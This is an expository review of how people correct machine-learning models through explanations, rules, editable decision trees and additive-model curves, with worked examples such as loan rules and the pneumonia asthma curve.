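People take explanations as evidence of what a model has learned. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a program learning to classify tiny black-and-white images. Its predictions were the same in all three sessions. Without explanations, six students believed that it had learned the correct rule. Eleven believed this when the explanations came to match the rule, and only two when they did not. Schramowski's team also found, in a study of 106 people, that participants lost trust in a program that predicted correctly if its explanations were wrong. Participants in both studies watched the program but did not correct it.

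The choice of which cases people see therefore matters. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) points out that a program that picks its own questions may never ask about its worst mistakes. In active learning, for example, a network may ask Alice only about the animals it classifies with low confidence, such as those on patchy snow. If it classifies every animal in deep snow as a wolf with high confidence, it would then never show her a husky in deep snow. She would see reasonable predictions with reasonable explanations and conclude that the network was ready.

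The team demonstrated this with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 separate clusters. The classifier started with a handful of labelled points, which covered only some of the clusters. After 140 questions, it was still requesting labels for points near the red clusters it had already found, and it labelled the other red clusters blue with high confidence.

In a follow-up, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, define the resulting "narrative bias" as the average error on the cases shown, minus the model's error on all cases:

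bias = (1/T) Σ Lₜ(xₜ) − R

Here T is the number of rounds, Lₜ(xₜ) is the model's error on the case it showed in round t, and R is its expected error on all cases at the end. If the model was wrong on two of the 20 photographs Alice saw but is wrong on 30% of all photographs, the bias is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, so the model looks 20 percentage points better than it is.

Their remedy is to let the user choose the cases. The program summarises the whole model in a small set of rules, typically between five and 30, and shows which cases each rule covers. The user looks for a rule that is wrong and supplies a case that contradicts it. If Alice saw the rule "if there is snow, then wolf", she would go straight to the husky in the garden. In simulations, this approach produced models as good as or better than those from other ways of choosing cases, even when the simulated user made mistakes.

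The rules are also a post-hoc explanation, and they may summarise the model too roughly. Popordanoska and colleagues prove a limit on the error this can leave. If the rules never disagree with the model they summarise on more than 5% of cases, an ideal user who has corrected every fault visible in the rules may still have a model that is wrong on up to 10%. Half of that comes from the gap between the model and its rules, and half from the gap between the perfect model and the rules that would summarise it. Reading a full set of rules also takes more effort than judging one photograph, so the researchers suggest switching between the two, for example by showing the rules only occasionally or when the user's answers have stopped changing the model.

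*FIND* (2020) also lets users correct a text classifier on more than one case at a time. The classifier is a neural network that learns its own features, each of which responds to certain words and phrases. FIND shows every feature as a word cloud and asks people which class the words suggest. If a feature in a review classifier responds to "excellent" and "delightful", but the network counts it as a sign of a negative review, the user can switch it off. FIND then sets the feature's connections to the output to zero, keeps the other features as they are, and retrains only the last layer on the original data.

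Unlike a penalty, this guarantees that the network no longer uses the feature. But a word cloud can mix sensible words with misleading ones, and the user can only keep or reject the whole feature. Any confound also remains in the original data, so the retrained layer may pick it up again through the features she kept.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Users may draw conclusions that an explanation cannot support, even when the explanation is faithful and the cases are representative. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning for *Explanation Navigator*, about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. Each person saw three explanations for one applicant, including a SHAP chart of how much each input had raised or lowered the score and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one input changed and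 the others stayed the same.

The participants correctly read what the explanations showed but rarely noticed what was missing. Four assumed from the SHAP chart that raising an input with a negative contribution would improve the score, although the chart shows only the effect of the current value. All nine took the steepness or shape of a curve as a measure of how much the input had mattered, and assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to others. Showing them all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct these beliefs, and some participants thought a second explanation confirmed what they had misread in the first.

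The same mistakes would matter if users were correcting the model, which these participants were not. After seeing one heat map, Alice might believe that her network relies on snow in every photograph, and mark snow where it didn't affect the prediction. Or she might believe that the network no longer relies on snow, and stop looking for it too early.

In an online study of 316 people, Xuan and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are. Each participant answered ten questions. The explanation could not answer six of them, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only the explanation and a short note on its purpose recognised 29% of these questions for the SHAP chart and 16% for the curves. People who had first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation recognised 50% and 34%. Those whose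 chatbot also supplied a second explanation that did answer the question did best, at 66% and 61%, but still missed more than a third.

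## Judging, writing and editing rules

With rule feedback, a user accepts, rejects, writes or edits an if-then statement that covers many cases, such as "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age above 24". A user who corrects a heat map has seen the reasons for only one prediction. The experts in Možina's studies left the program to work out how broadly each reason applied, but a rule's conditions determine which cases it covers.

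How much users have to write varies a great deal between systems. Some systems draft the rules, and users only accept or reject them. Others let users change a condition in a rule that describes a trained model, and a few let them rewrite the whole model as a decision tree.

### Accepting or rejecting a rule

Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, describe INTERVAL, a system that drafts rules for classifying texts. It starts with 20 labelled texts per class and a large collection of unlabelled ones. Each round has four steps:

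1. The program picks an unlabelled text from a group of similar texts that the current classifier is unsure about, and the expert labels it.
2. The program searches for rules that fit this text and predict the expert's label. A rule must cover at least 100 unlabelled texts and be right about at least 75% of the labelled texts it covers.
3. The expert accepts or rejects the most precise of these rules.
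4. The program uses every accepted rule to label all the unlabelled texts it covers, and retrains the classifier.

One text in the experiments, correctly labelled world news, was a story in which India's prime minister called the international environment favourable to the country's development. INTERVAL proposed one rule that stories containing "prime minister" are world news and another that stories containing "international" are world news. The simulated expert accepted the first rule but rejected the second because "international" also appears in other sections, such as business.

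Some rules use words suggested by a language model instead of words in the text. The review "I have been to this restaurant 3 times. I won't go back" is clearly a complaint, but it contains no obviously negative word. INTERVAL adds the unfinished sentence "Overall, the experience is ..." and has a language model suggest endings, such as "terrible". The rule "if the suggested endings include 'terrible', the review is negative" can then cover reviews that have no words in common.

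Accepted rules are sometimes wrong, and they can disagree about a text. INTERVAL therefore trains two models. The first, called the teacher, combines the accepted rules into one label for each text they cover. The second, called the student, is the classifier that the user keeps. It learns from both kinds of label:

loss = (error on the expert's labels) + λ × (error on the teacher's labels)

The number λ sets how much the teacher's labels count. Once trained, the student uses only the text, not the rules. Accepting a rule changes the training labels but doesn't determine what the student relies on. The student might learn to recognise world news by other words that are common in stories about prime ministers. Judging rules in this way can improve prediction alignment but doesn't ensure reason alignment.

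An expert also needs to know whether to accept a broad rule that is often wrong. To find out, Karamanolakis and his co-authors trained students on different selections of rules that experts had written for six datasets, with more than 1,000 combinations of teacher and student for each dataset. They then looked for the weight w that best fitted the results to

student's F1 ≈ precision^w × coverage^(1 − w),

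where precision is the share of the teacher's labels that are right and coverage is the share of texts it labels. The weight on precision was larger than the weight on coverage for every dataset, from 0.54 for news stories to 1.00 for text messages. On YouTube comments, some teachers with an F1 below 0.2 produced students with an F1 above 0.8. A teacher that labels only a few texts gets a low score itself, but if those labels are right, the student can learn from them and go on to classify the rest. The expert should therefore turn down a broad rule that she doesn't trust.

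### How much a rule judgement may cost

With 50 questions about texts and 50 about rules, INTERVAL reached an average F1 of 0.83 on the six datasets. The best method that asked only for labels reached 0.76 with 100 questions, and INTERVAL matched that score with ten questions. This comparison assumes that judging a rule takes no more work than giving a label. The researchers therefore also fixed the total effort at that of 100 labels and increased the assumed effort per rule judgement until INTERVAL lost its advantage.

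| Task | Highest price at which rule judgements still paid off, in labels |
|---|---|
| Restaurant and business reviews: positive or negative | 9 |
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 8 |
| YouTube comments: spam or not | 4 |
| Text messages: spam or not | 4 |
| News stories: four topics | 4 |
| Questions: six types | 2 |

On the restaurant and business reviews, a label and a rule judgement together used ten units of the budget at the highest price, so the budget covered about ten of each. These did as well as 100 labels. The average limit was 5.2 labels per rule. Asking about several rules for the same text added little benefit, and the average F1 was slightly lower with up to five rules per text than with one.

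These figures are upper limits and don't show how much effort a rule takes, because the expert was a simulated user. It had the correct labels for all the texts and accepted a rule if the rule's accuracy was above a set threshold. A person has to estimate that accuracy from the rule's wording and one example.

Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Weak Supervision*, did ask people such questions, and on average they answered questions about rules faster than questions about single cases. If that held for INTERVAL, judging a rule would take well under the limit of two labels. But the earlier system's text rules were about single words and short phrases. A rule about what a language model would say about a restaurant may take longer to judge, and people can also answer quickly but wrongly.

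### Changing one condition without retraining

Sometimes the training data are correct but out of date. Suppose a bank that used to lend to people over 24 now wants to lend only to people over 30. Its model learned from decisions made under the old limit. The bank could relabel its old records, which takes a lot of work, or wait until it has enough new ones.

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a quicker way to correct a model. A separate program first summarises the trained model in a small set of if-then rules. The user can edit a rule by adding or deleting a condition, changing a number, or changing the answer. An extra layer, called the overlay, then applies the edit to new cases without changing the model.

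In this example, a loan officer changes "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age above 24" to "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age above 30". The next applicant, Ben, is 27 and earns 60,000:

1. The model approves Ben's application.
2. The overlay finds that he meets the old rule but not the new one, which implies that the bank should refuse him.
3. It changes the age in a copy of his application to 23, one year below the old limit, and runs the model on the copy.
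4. If the model refuses the copy, the overlay refuses Ben.

The third step tests whether Ben's age changed the model's decision. The model may use dozens of facts that the short rule leaves out. If Ben has large savings, for example, it might have approved him at 23 too, and the overlay would then let the approval stand. Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. Under their hard constraint, the overlay always follows the edited rule. A bank with a legal age limit would need the hard constraint.

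But the hard version can do more than the officer intended. She wanted to change one number, but she has also made the whole rule binding, and the rule is only a rough summary of the model. The edited rule would approve everyone over 30 who earns more than 50,000, including a 40-year-old whom the model had refused because of her debts.

The soft version, by contrast, works only if the model has learned something close to the old rule. If the model hardly uses age, changing 27 to 23 in the copy does not change its prediction, so the edit has no effect.

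Both problems appeared in the experiments, in which a simulated user took its corrections from rules learned on the complete dataset. When the model had seen a fifth or more of the data, soft constraints improved its accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than hard ones. The exception was a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, where fixed rules determine the answer and hard constraints did best. When the model had seen only 2% of the data, soft constraints soon fell behind active learning with regular retraining, while hard constraints quickly overtook active learning. Daly's team suggest that a widening gap between the soft and hard answers could be a signal to retrain.

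### Generating cases that obey the rule

The overlay's designers describe it as a patch. As patches accumulate, the system becomes harder to understand and maintain, and running the model a second time can slow its answers. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the overlay paper, instead edits the model itself by adding training cases that obey the new rule.

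A rule in FROTE determines the outcome only for the cases it covers. "Approve if age is above 30" would leave Ben's case open, so the officer has to write a rule for people between the two age limits: "if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24 but not above 30, refuse". If the bank permits changes to its records, FROTE can first relabel or remove past applicants whose outcomes contradict this rule.

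FROTE then creates each new applicant at a random point between a past applicant covered by the rule and one of the five most similar applicants that the rule also covers. If the first is 26 and earns 55,000, and the second is 29 and earns 70,000, a point a third of the way along gives a 27-year-old who earns 60,000. For facts that are not numbers, such as occupation, FROTE takes the most common value among the similar applicants. It gives the new applicant the rule's label, "refuse", whatever the bank decided about the real applicants.

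Rules for a new policy may cover very few people in the old records. If a rule covers fewer than six, FROTE chooses examples to copy by ignoring the condition whose removal would bring in the most cases. It then adjusts the copies to meet the full rule.

After each batch of made-up cases, FROTE retrains the model and keeps the batch only if it reduces

J = Σ P(r) × (disagreement with rule r) + P(none) × (error on all other cases).

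P(r) is the share of cases that rule r covers, and P(none) is the share that no rule covers. The last term protects the rest of the model, because a batch that corrected Ben's case but worsened many other decisions would raise J. FROTE doesn't know how common each kind of case will be in future, so when choosing batches it gives equal weight to agreement with the rules and performance elsewhere.

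Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight datasets with three kinds of model. To simulate users, they extracted rules from a trained model and altered them at random. Generating cases improved the models more than relabelling alone, especially when the original data contained few or no cases that the new rules covered. In the clearest example, a linear classifier for wine quality, agreement with the rules rose by 35 percentage points, while F1 on other cases fell by about two.

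They also compared FROTE with the overlay on three datasets, using the same three kinds of model. FROTE had the best combined score in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was a random forest that predicted people's incomes, where the soft overlay gained 0.11 and FROTE gained 0.04. On a mushroom dataset, the hard overlay raised a linear model's agreement with the rules by 0.20 but cut F1 on the remaining cases by 0.17. FROTE raised agreement by 0.05 and left F1 on those cases unchanged.

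Part of that loss probably arises because the overlay treats "approve above 30" as also meaning "refuse from 25 to 30", whereas this test counted any change outside the new rule as an error. Randomly altered rules may also differ more from the original model than a moved age limit does, and soft constraints suit small changes like that one.

If FROTE adds too many made-up cases, the harm to the rest of the model outweighs the better agreement with the rules. How many is too many depends on the data and the model. FROTE also can't guarantee that the model will refuse every 27-year-old, because the edit only influences training. It is designed only for data in tables.

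It can also teach the model a mistaken rule. To measure the harm, the researchers gave FROTE a rule that did not hold in the test data, for a region where the model had no training cases. They varied the share of made-up cases that followed the rule. On the wine data, accuracy in that region rose by 0.45 when 60% of the made-up cases followed the rule, but by 0.34 when all of them did. On the mushroom data, 80% worked better than 100%, and on a breast cancer dataset the share made almost no difference. The results varied widely between runs. A user could therefore protect the model by stating how sure she is of a rule, but Teso and colleagues point out that such probabilities are hard to get from experts. An expert who is confident but wrong would still give a high probability.

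*AIMEE* (2022) presents an interactive tool that similarly uses people's rules to prepare the training data for the next version of a model. In *AIMEE: An Exploratory Study*, Piorkowski, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2023) report two later studies of the tool, with 23 participants in total, and found that people interpreted its rules correctly.

### When rules conflict

Suppose another officer adds the rule "if salary is above 50,000 and the applicant has a master's degree, approve". If Ben has a master's degree, he should be refused under one rule and approved under the other. Two rules conflict when they have different outcomes and at least one possible case meets the conditions of both.

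Daly and colleagues leave this problem out of their experiments by using only rules that do not conflict. In practice, they say, the system would have to show a user which other rules her edit affects. FROTE also needs rules without conflicts, but Alkan's team suggest three ways to get them:

- Take the overlap out of both rules. Neither rule then applies to Ben, so his case depends on what the model learned from the old records, which reflect the old age limit.
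- Write a separate rule for the overlap that mixes the two answers. FROTE might then label half of the made-up applicants like Ben "approve" and the other half "refuse".
- Ask the officers to agree.

Only the last of these establishes what the bank wants. The first two make the rules consistent, but they decide Ben's application using old data or a compromise that neither officer proposed.

Conflicts are likely to become common as people add rules. Alkan and colleagues tried to assemble conflict-free sets of 15 or 20 rules, but for some datasets they couldn't find any, even with 500 rules to choose from. Those rules were random alterations, so they may have conflicted more often than rules written by coworkers who follow the same policy.

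A rule can also cause trouble without contradicting another one, if it suits the case that prompted it but not the others it covers. Lee and Teo studied this in *RuleEdit* with 21 health professionals and students, who assessed how well stroke patients could raise a hand to the mouth. A neural network rated each movement, as did three simple rules that applied thresholds to its measurements. Participants could select rules and change their thresholds. The system then averaged the rules' ratings with those of the network, which stayed the same.

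Before participants committed to an edit, the system could preview how the edit would shift the cases and the model's performance. Previewing the shifts raised the improvement for the patient in question from 11.5% to 36.4%. However, when Lee and Teo pooled the edits and applied them to all patients, performance could get worse. A threshold that corrects one patient's rating may be wrong for another, so the preview has to show the effect on other cases too.

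### Rewriting a whole tree

In *Editable XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) wanted people to be able to rewrite all of a model's reasoning, rather than only change one part, such as an age limit. They first gave 14 people at a university a basic editor for decision trees and watched them build rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each participant also received a ready-made guideline rule for every task.

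The guideline rules were more accurate than those most participants wrote, but most participants preferred rules that made sense to them. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Participants also struggled to choose thresholds. For example, they knew that blood pressure mattered for heart disease, but not which value should count as high. Some kept adjusting their trees with little improvement, and one started over after four rounds. Participants wanted suggestions for thresholds and for improving parts of the tree, as long as they could keep the rest.

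The researchers then built CoExplain, which combines a neural network with a decision tree that people can edit. It shows the network as a tree, turns a tree the user has written into a network, and improves that network within limits the user sets.

CoExplain uses distillation to show a network as a tree. It trains the tree to predict the network's answers instead of the correct ones, so the tree imitates the network, including its mistakes. In the main study, the trees gave the same answer as the network in about 97% of cases.

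The conversion from tree to network follows the structure of the tree. For the loan rule, the first layer of the network has two units for each condition, one for "true" and one for "false". Let s be 1 if salary − 50,000 is above zero and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 if age − 24 is above zero and 0 otherwise. The units s′ and a′ have the opposite values. The later layers compute

approve = max(0, s + a − 1)

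refuse = min(1, s′ + max(0, s + a′ − 1)).

The expression max(0, s + a − 1) works as "and", because it is 1 only if both s and a are 1. Taking the smaller of 1 and a sum works as "or". For a 22-year-old who earns 60,000, s is 1 and a is 0, so "approve" is 0 and "refuse" is 1, as in the tree. CoExplain replaces the jump between 0 and 1 in the first layer with a smooth curve, because training has to measure the effect of small changes. It also adds spare units with weights of zero, which do nothing at first but let the network learn more.

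The age limit of 24 is now a number in the network that training can adjust. The user can ask for one of two kinds of improvement. In the more cautious kind, only the thresholds change, and she can lock any that she wants to keep. In the other, the whole network trains, and CoExplain distils a new tree from it, which may have different conditions in a different order. To limit such changes, training minimises

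L = L_data + λ_b × L_behaviour + λ_t × L_topology.

L_data measures errors on the training data. L_behaviour measures how far the new tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree. L_topology depends on the edit distance between the two trees, which is the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. The user sets λ_b and λ_t with two sliders. When both are near zero, the new tree simply fits the data, and raising them brings it closer to the user's own tree.

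Outside CoExplain's cautious mode, the user can also protect individual rules from structural changes. These rules may still change, because training only penalizes changes to them; freezing them could keep accuracy low. Thresholds that she locks in the cautious mode stay fixed. CoExplain shows its suggestion next to her tree, with a list of the edits, and she can accept all or part of it.

### The CoExplain experiment

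The main study had 43 participants, aged 19 to 30, from a similar university population. One group could only read a tree that described the model. A second group could edit the tree but got no suggestions, and the third used CoExplain. All three groups worked on the income, house-price and heart-disease tasks, each with four or five inputs.

The researchers deliberately created disagreement between the participants and the model. They split each dataset in two, dividing the income and heart disease data by gender and the house price data by building age. They trained the model on one part and derived a guideline rule from the other. Participants received this guideline as background knowledge and as a starting point for their own rules.

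| Average for each group | Read-only | Editable | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers predicted correctly with the tree in view, range over the tasks | 62–77% | 88–93% | 88–94% |
| Accuracy on the kind of data the model was trained on | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the kind of data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edits separating the final tree from the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
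| Changes made by the participant | – | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Editing time in minutes | – | 7.18 | 3.36 |

People who could edit the tree predicted the model's answers much better than those who could only read it, even before they saw the tree again. However, the editors had largely written their model themselves, while the read-only group had to learn one they hadn't written. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Editing clearly left people with a model they understood, but the study doesn't show that it helped them understand the original network.

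The original network was also the most accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. Editing without help lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of that loss. The result was still nine points below the original network, though Chen, Bai and colleagues describe it as near-optimal. Participants with CoExplain also needed less than half the time and about a third fewer changes than those without help.

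The results for alignment are harder to interpret because the researchers measured it as agreement with the guidelines they had supplied. This report treats accuracy on the guideline data as a measure of prediction alignment, and the distance between the trees as a measure of reason alignment. The editing groups' accuracy was more than 20 points higher on average, but the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. The effect varied strongly from task to task, so the study does not establish a general gain in prediction alignment.

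The overall difference in tree distance was significant, but the design made it likely. The read-only tree described a model trained on other data, and nobody could change it. The other two groups had the guideline in front of them, and someone who copied it exactly would have had a perfect score. A participant who improved the guideline with her own knowledge would have counted as less aligned, even though most of the 14 participants in the earlier study had wanted to make such improvements.

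Participants accepted about 90% of CoExplain's suggestions, but this may not mean they agreed with them. Some welcomed help with numbers they did not know, such as a normal maximum heart rate. Others deferred to the system, including one who tried to use the age of a house, saw CoExplain drop it several times, and concluded that "maybe I should just follow the AI". Another participant objected when CoExplain removed the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. If people defer to the suggestions, the final tree may reflect the training data more than their own beliefs.

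The researchers also estimated how many labels it would take to match CoExplain's average result on the heart-disease task. They simulated a user who labelled patients according to the guideline tree, and retrained the network on those labels. The network needed 148 labels, which would take about 16 minutes at 6.6 seconds per label, a figure from an earlier study. Editing took 3.36 minutes. However, the people who edited started with the guideline itself, while the network had to reconstruct it from labelled patients. Someone who can recognise the right answer for a patient but has no written rule would have been slower to start editing the tree.

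People also need to be able to read a tree before they can rewrite it. The study limited its trees to four levels and 16 outcomes. A computer can still easily train the network of 20,460 units that would correspond to a full ten-level tree, but few people would want to edit a tree that large. Chen's team suggest dividing large models into parts that people can edit separately. They tried this with rules from a textbook on reading electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They turned the book's nine steps into nine connected trees and trained a network for each. Together, the networks were 92% accurate over 21 possible diagnoses. The rules came straight from the textbook, so it is still unknown how well a cardiologist could revise one tree without upsetting the others that depend on it.

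## Editing a model's curves and choosing among equally accurate models

In a decision tree, changing a condition near the top affects every branch below it. A generalised additive model is easier to edit in parts because it treats each feature separately. Its prediction is a constant plus one contribution per feature:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

If x₁ is a patient's age, f₁(x₁) is the amount this age adds to or subtracts from the score. β₀ is the constant. Each f is a curve that a program can plot for a user to edit. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability. A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, and each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

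Early additive models used smooth curves called splines, while later ones build the curves from small decision trees or neural networks (*Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, 2025). Most programs divide a feature into ranges and give each range one value, so the curve is a series of steps. Some also add terms for pairs of features, which they draw as heat maps.

### The asthma curve

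In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used this model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

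The most accurate models in that project were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting.

Two decades later, Caruana's team trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. The model had an AUC of 0.857 with pair terms and 0.854 without, against 0.846 for a random forest. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. In the additive model's curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, as asthma did. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody had noticed the chest-pain pattern in the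 1990s because the rule-based model had no rule about it.

A clinician can set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The training procedure centres each curve so that its average contribution is zero, so removing one does not shift the average score. If asthma takes 0.4 off a patient's score and everything else about her adds up to −2.2, setting the asthma curve to zero raises her predicted risk from 6.9% to 10%.

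The edited model may well score worse on the old records. The asthma patients in the test set also received intensive care, so they died as rarely as the unedited model predicts. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that models score better on such a test if they learn these patterns. He considers the unedited model good for health insurers, who can assume that patients will get the usual care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk without that care, which the records do not show. Setting the curve to zero is therefore only a cautious guess. It treats asthma as having no effect on risk, although Caruana and colleagues believe that untreated patients with asthma are at much higher risk.

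### GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, which lets people edit an additive model in a web browser:

1. The tool shows the curve for one feature, and the user selects part of it.
2. She can drag that part up or down, replace it with a straight line, flatten it to the height of either end, or set it to zero. She can also make it rise or fall steadily, in which case the tool finds the steady curve that changes the existing one least.
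3. The tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all cases, for the cases in the selected part, or for a group such as women. It also lists the features on which the affected cases differ most from the rest.
4. She keeps or discards the edit. The tool records every edit she keeps, with a note of her reasons, and she can undo it later.

Wang's team used the tool with a physician to edit Caruana's pneumonia model. The model's predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to the level of patients 30 years younger. The team raised the risk for these patients to match that of slightly younger ones. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, disproportionately women, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two of them. The team also set the asthma curve to zero. The 5,000 patients came from the training data, so the tool's scores could help catch an accidental mistake but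 could not show how well the edited model would do on new patients.

A second model, which predicted whether children would need treatment for sepsis, shows that editing a curve can require medical knowledge. The predicted risk rose unevenly with the child's breathing rate. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have smoothed it but removed a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. The physician therefore preferred the tool that changes a curve only as much as needed to stop it from falling.

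The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many of those readings were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues consider false alarms the greater danger in prostate cancer screening and would edit differently there. The right shape for a curve can therefore depend on which mistakes the user most wants to avoid.

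In the user evaluation, seven data scientists who had already built additive models at work each spent about an hour with a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tool an average of 7.00 for enjoyment, 6.14 for ease of use and 5.86 for ease of understanding. The study had no comparison tool and did not measure whether the edits improved the model.

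The participants also disagreed about what to edit. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from 0% to 3% of income. Five people found this reasonable, because someone without debts may have little experience with loans, but two of the five removed the rise anyway. One did not want to punish people for having no debt. The other wanted a steady curve and expected features such as the number of open accounts to reflect inexperience instead. A third kept the rise but smoothed it, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

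### How a removed effect can return

Other features can make up for a deleted curve, as the participant with the open accounts hoped, but they can also preserve an effect that the user wants to remove. For example, if many patients with asthma also have chronic lung disease, the curve for that disease may still lower their scores after a clinician sets the asthma curve to zero.

Deleting asthma from the data and retraining can make this worse, because the curves of correlated features then change. Suppose that asthma lowers the score by 0.4 and wheezing has no effect of its own, but 60% of patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. Ignoring all other features, a model trained without asthma will give wheezing an effect of about

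−0.4 × (0.60 − 0.05) = −0.22.

The model now also underestimates the risk for wheezing patients who do not have asthma. It is therefore safer to keep asthma in the model during training, so that its own curve captures the effect, and to set that curve to zero afterwards.

The effect can also persist in the pair terms. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) edited a model that predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. They had trained it on data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Very shallow groundwater lowered the model's predicted risk, although wet soil near the surface makes sliding more likely. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and the ground had slid at just two of them.

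The researchers redrew the curves for groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river. But a pair term still treated strong shaking combined with shallow groundwater as safe, so they also rewrote parts of three pair terms. They left the curve for elevation alone, despite its large influence, because they did not know what shape it should have.

The edits lowered accuracy on the test sites from 80% to 75%, and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. They corrected the predictions for 56 sites but made the predictions for 109 others wrong. One of those 109 sites was 90 metres from a river and had shaken hard, but the ground had not slid. The original model had predicted this correctly by treating strong shaking near a river as protective, which makes no physical sense. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the ground stayed in place because of something the model had no data on, such as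 soil type.

They consider the loss of accuracy acceptable. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) similarly proposes training the most accurate additive model first and then letting an expert prune or extend it, even if accuracy falls. In the asthma case, the patients' treatment explains why a better model could score worse. In the earthquake case, however, the original curves may have been a useful substitute for soil type, at least around Christchurch. A test on another earthquake would help to show whether the edits improved the model.

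### Searching the set of good models

A user who dislikes a curve may not have to give up accuracy, because another model may fit the data almost as well with a different curve. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind that is nearly as good as the best one. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, define it as

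R(θ) = {ω : L(ω) ≤ θ}.

Here ω lists the constant and the height of every step in every curve. L is the training loss, which includes a penalty for each extra step to keep the model simple, or sparse. The threshold θ is the highest loss the user will accept. If the best model has a loss of 0.500 and the user accepts 1% more, θ is 0.505.

This set contains infinitely many models and has no simple formula, so Zhong's team approximate it with an ellipsoid, an oval in many dimensions:

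(ω − c)ᵀ Q (ω − c) ≤ 1.

The vector c is the centre, and the matrix Q determines how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction. An ellipsoid is a good starting point because the loss is roughly bowl-shaped near its lowest point. Suppose a model has two steps, and moving their heights by a and b raises the loss by 2a² + 0.02b². If the loss may rise by 0.005, the first step can move by up to 0.05 and the second by up to 0.5. The second step might cover only a few people, so the data constrain its height only loosely.

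The program starts with this bowl-shaped approximation, then makes the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping nearly all the models in it below θ. On four datasets, this took between 12 seconds and about seven minutes.

The user can then ask for a curve that only rises or only falls, and the program looks for a model in the ellipsoid that has one. If the user draws an exact curve, the program finds the model in the ellipsoid whose curve is closest, measured by the sum of squared differences in step height. In a diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure jumped at a reading of about 60, and the program found a version that only falls in 0.04 seconds. When the researchers drew a curve that removed the jump by raising the part to its left, no model in the ellipsoid matched it, and the closest one still had a small jump.

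GAM Changer would have drawn the curve exactly as requested, but without any guarantee of accuracy. Zhong and colleagues' method limits the loss of accuracy, so it may not give the user the exact curve she asked for. In the asthma case, if setting the curve to zero raised the loss on the old records above θ, the program would restore part of the misleading effect the clinician wanted to remove. It can also adjust the other curves to keep the loss low, so correlated features could take over some of the effect. These adjustments were small in the team's examples.

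The search is most useful where the data don't determine a curve's shape. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for a measure of lung function dipped suddenly at about 330. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, while some of the others had an upward one. Only about 0.012% of patients fell in that range, so even a large change to the curve there hardly affected the loss. Earlier research had traced the dip to missing measurements replaced with the average. The program found a model without the dip using one of the two methods the researchers tried.

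The accuracy a user gives up depends on the threshold. The table shows the test accuracy of the best model and the average test accuracy of models sampled from two ellipsoids.

| Prediction | Best model | Loss up to 1% higher | Loss up to 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest within two years | 69.6% | 68.3% | 64.9% |
| Loan default | 72.0% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| Diabetes | 76.0% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
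| Death in intensive care | 88.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

With the 1% threshold, the sampled models did about as well as the best one on three datasets, but scored more than a point lower on the arrests dataset.

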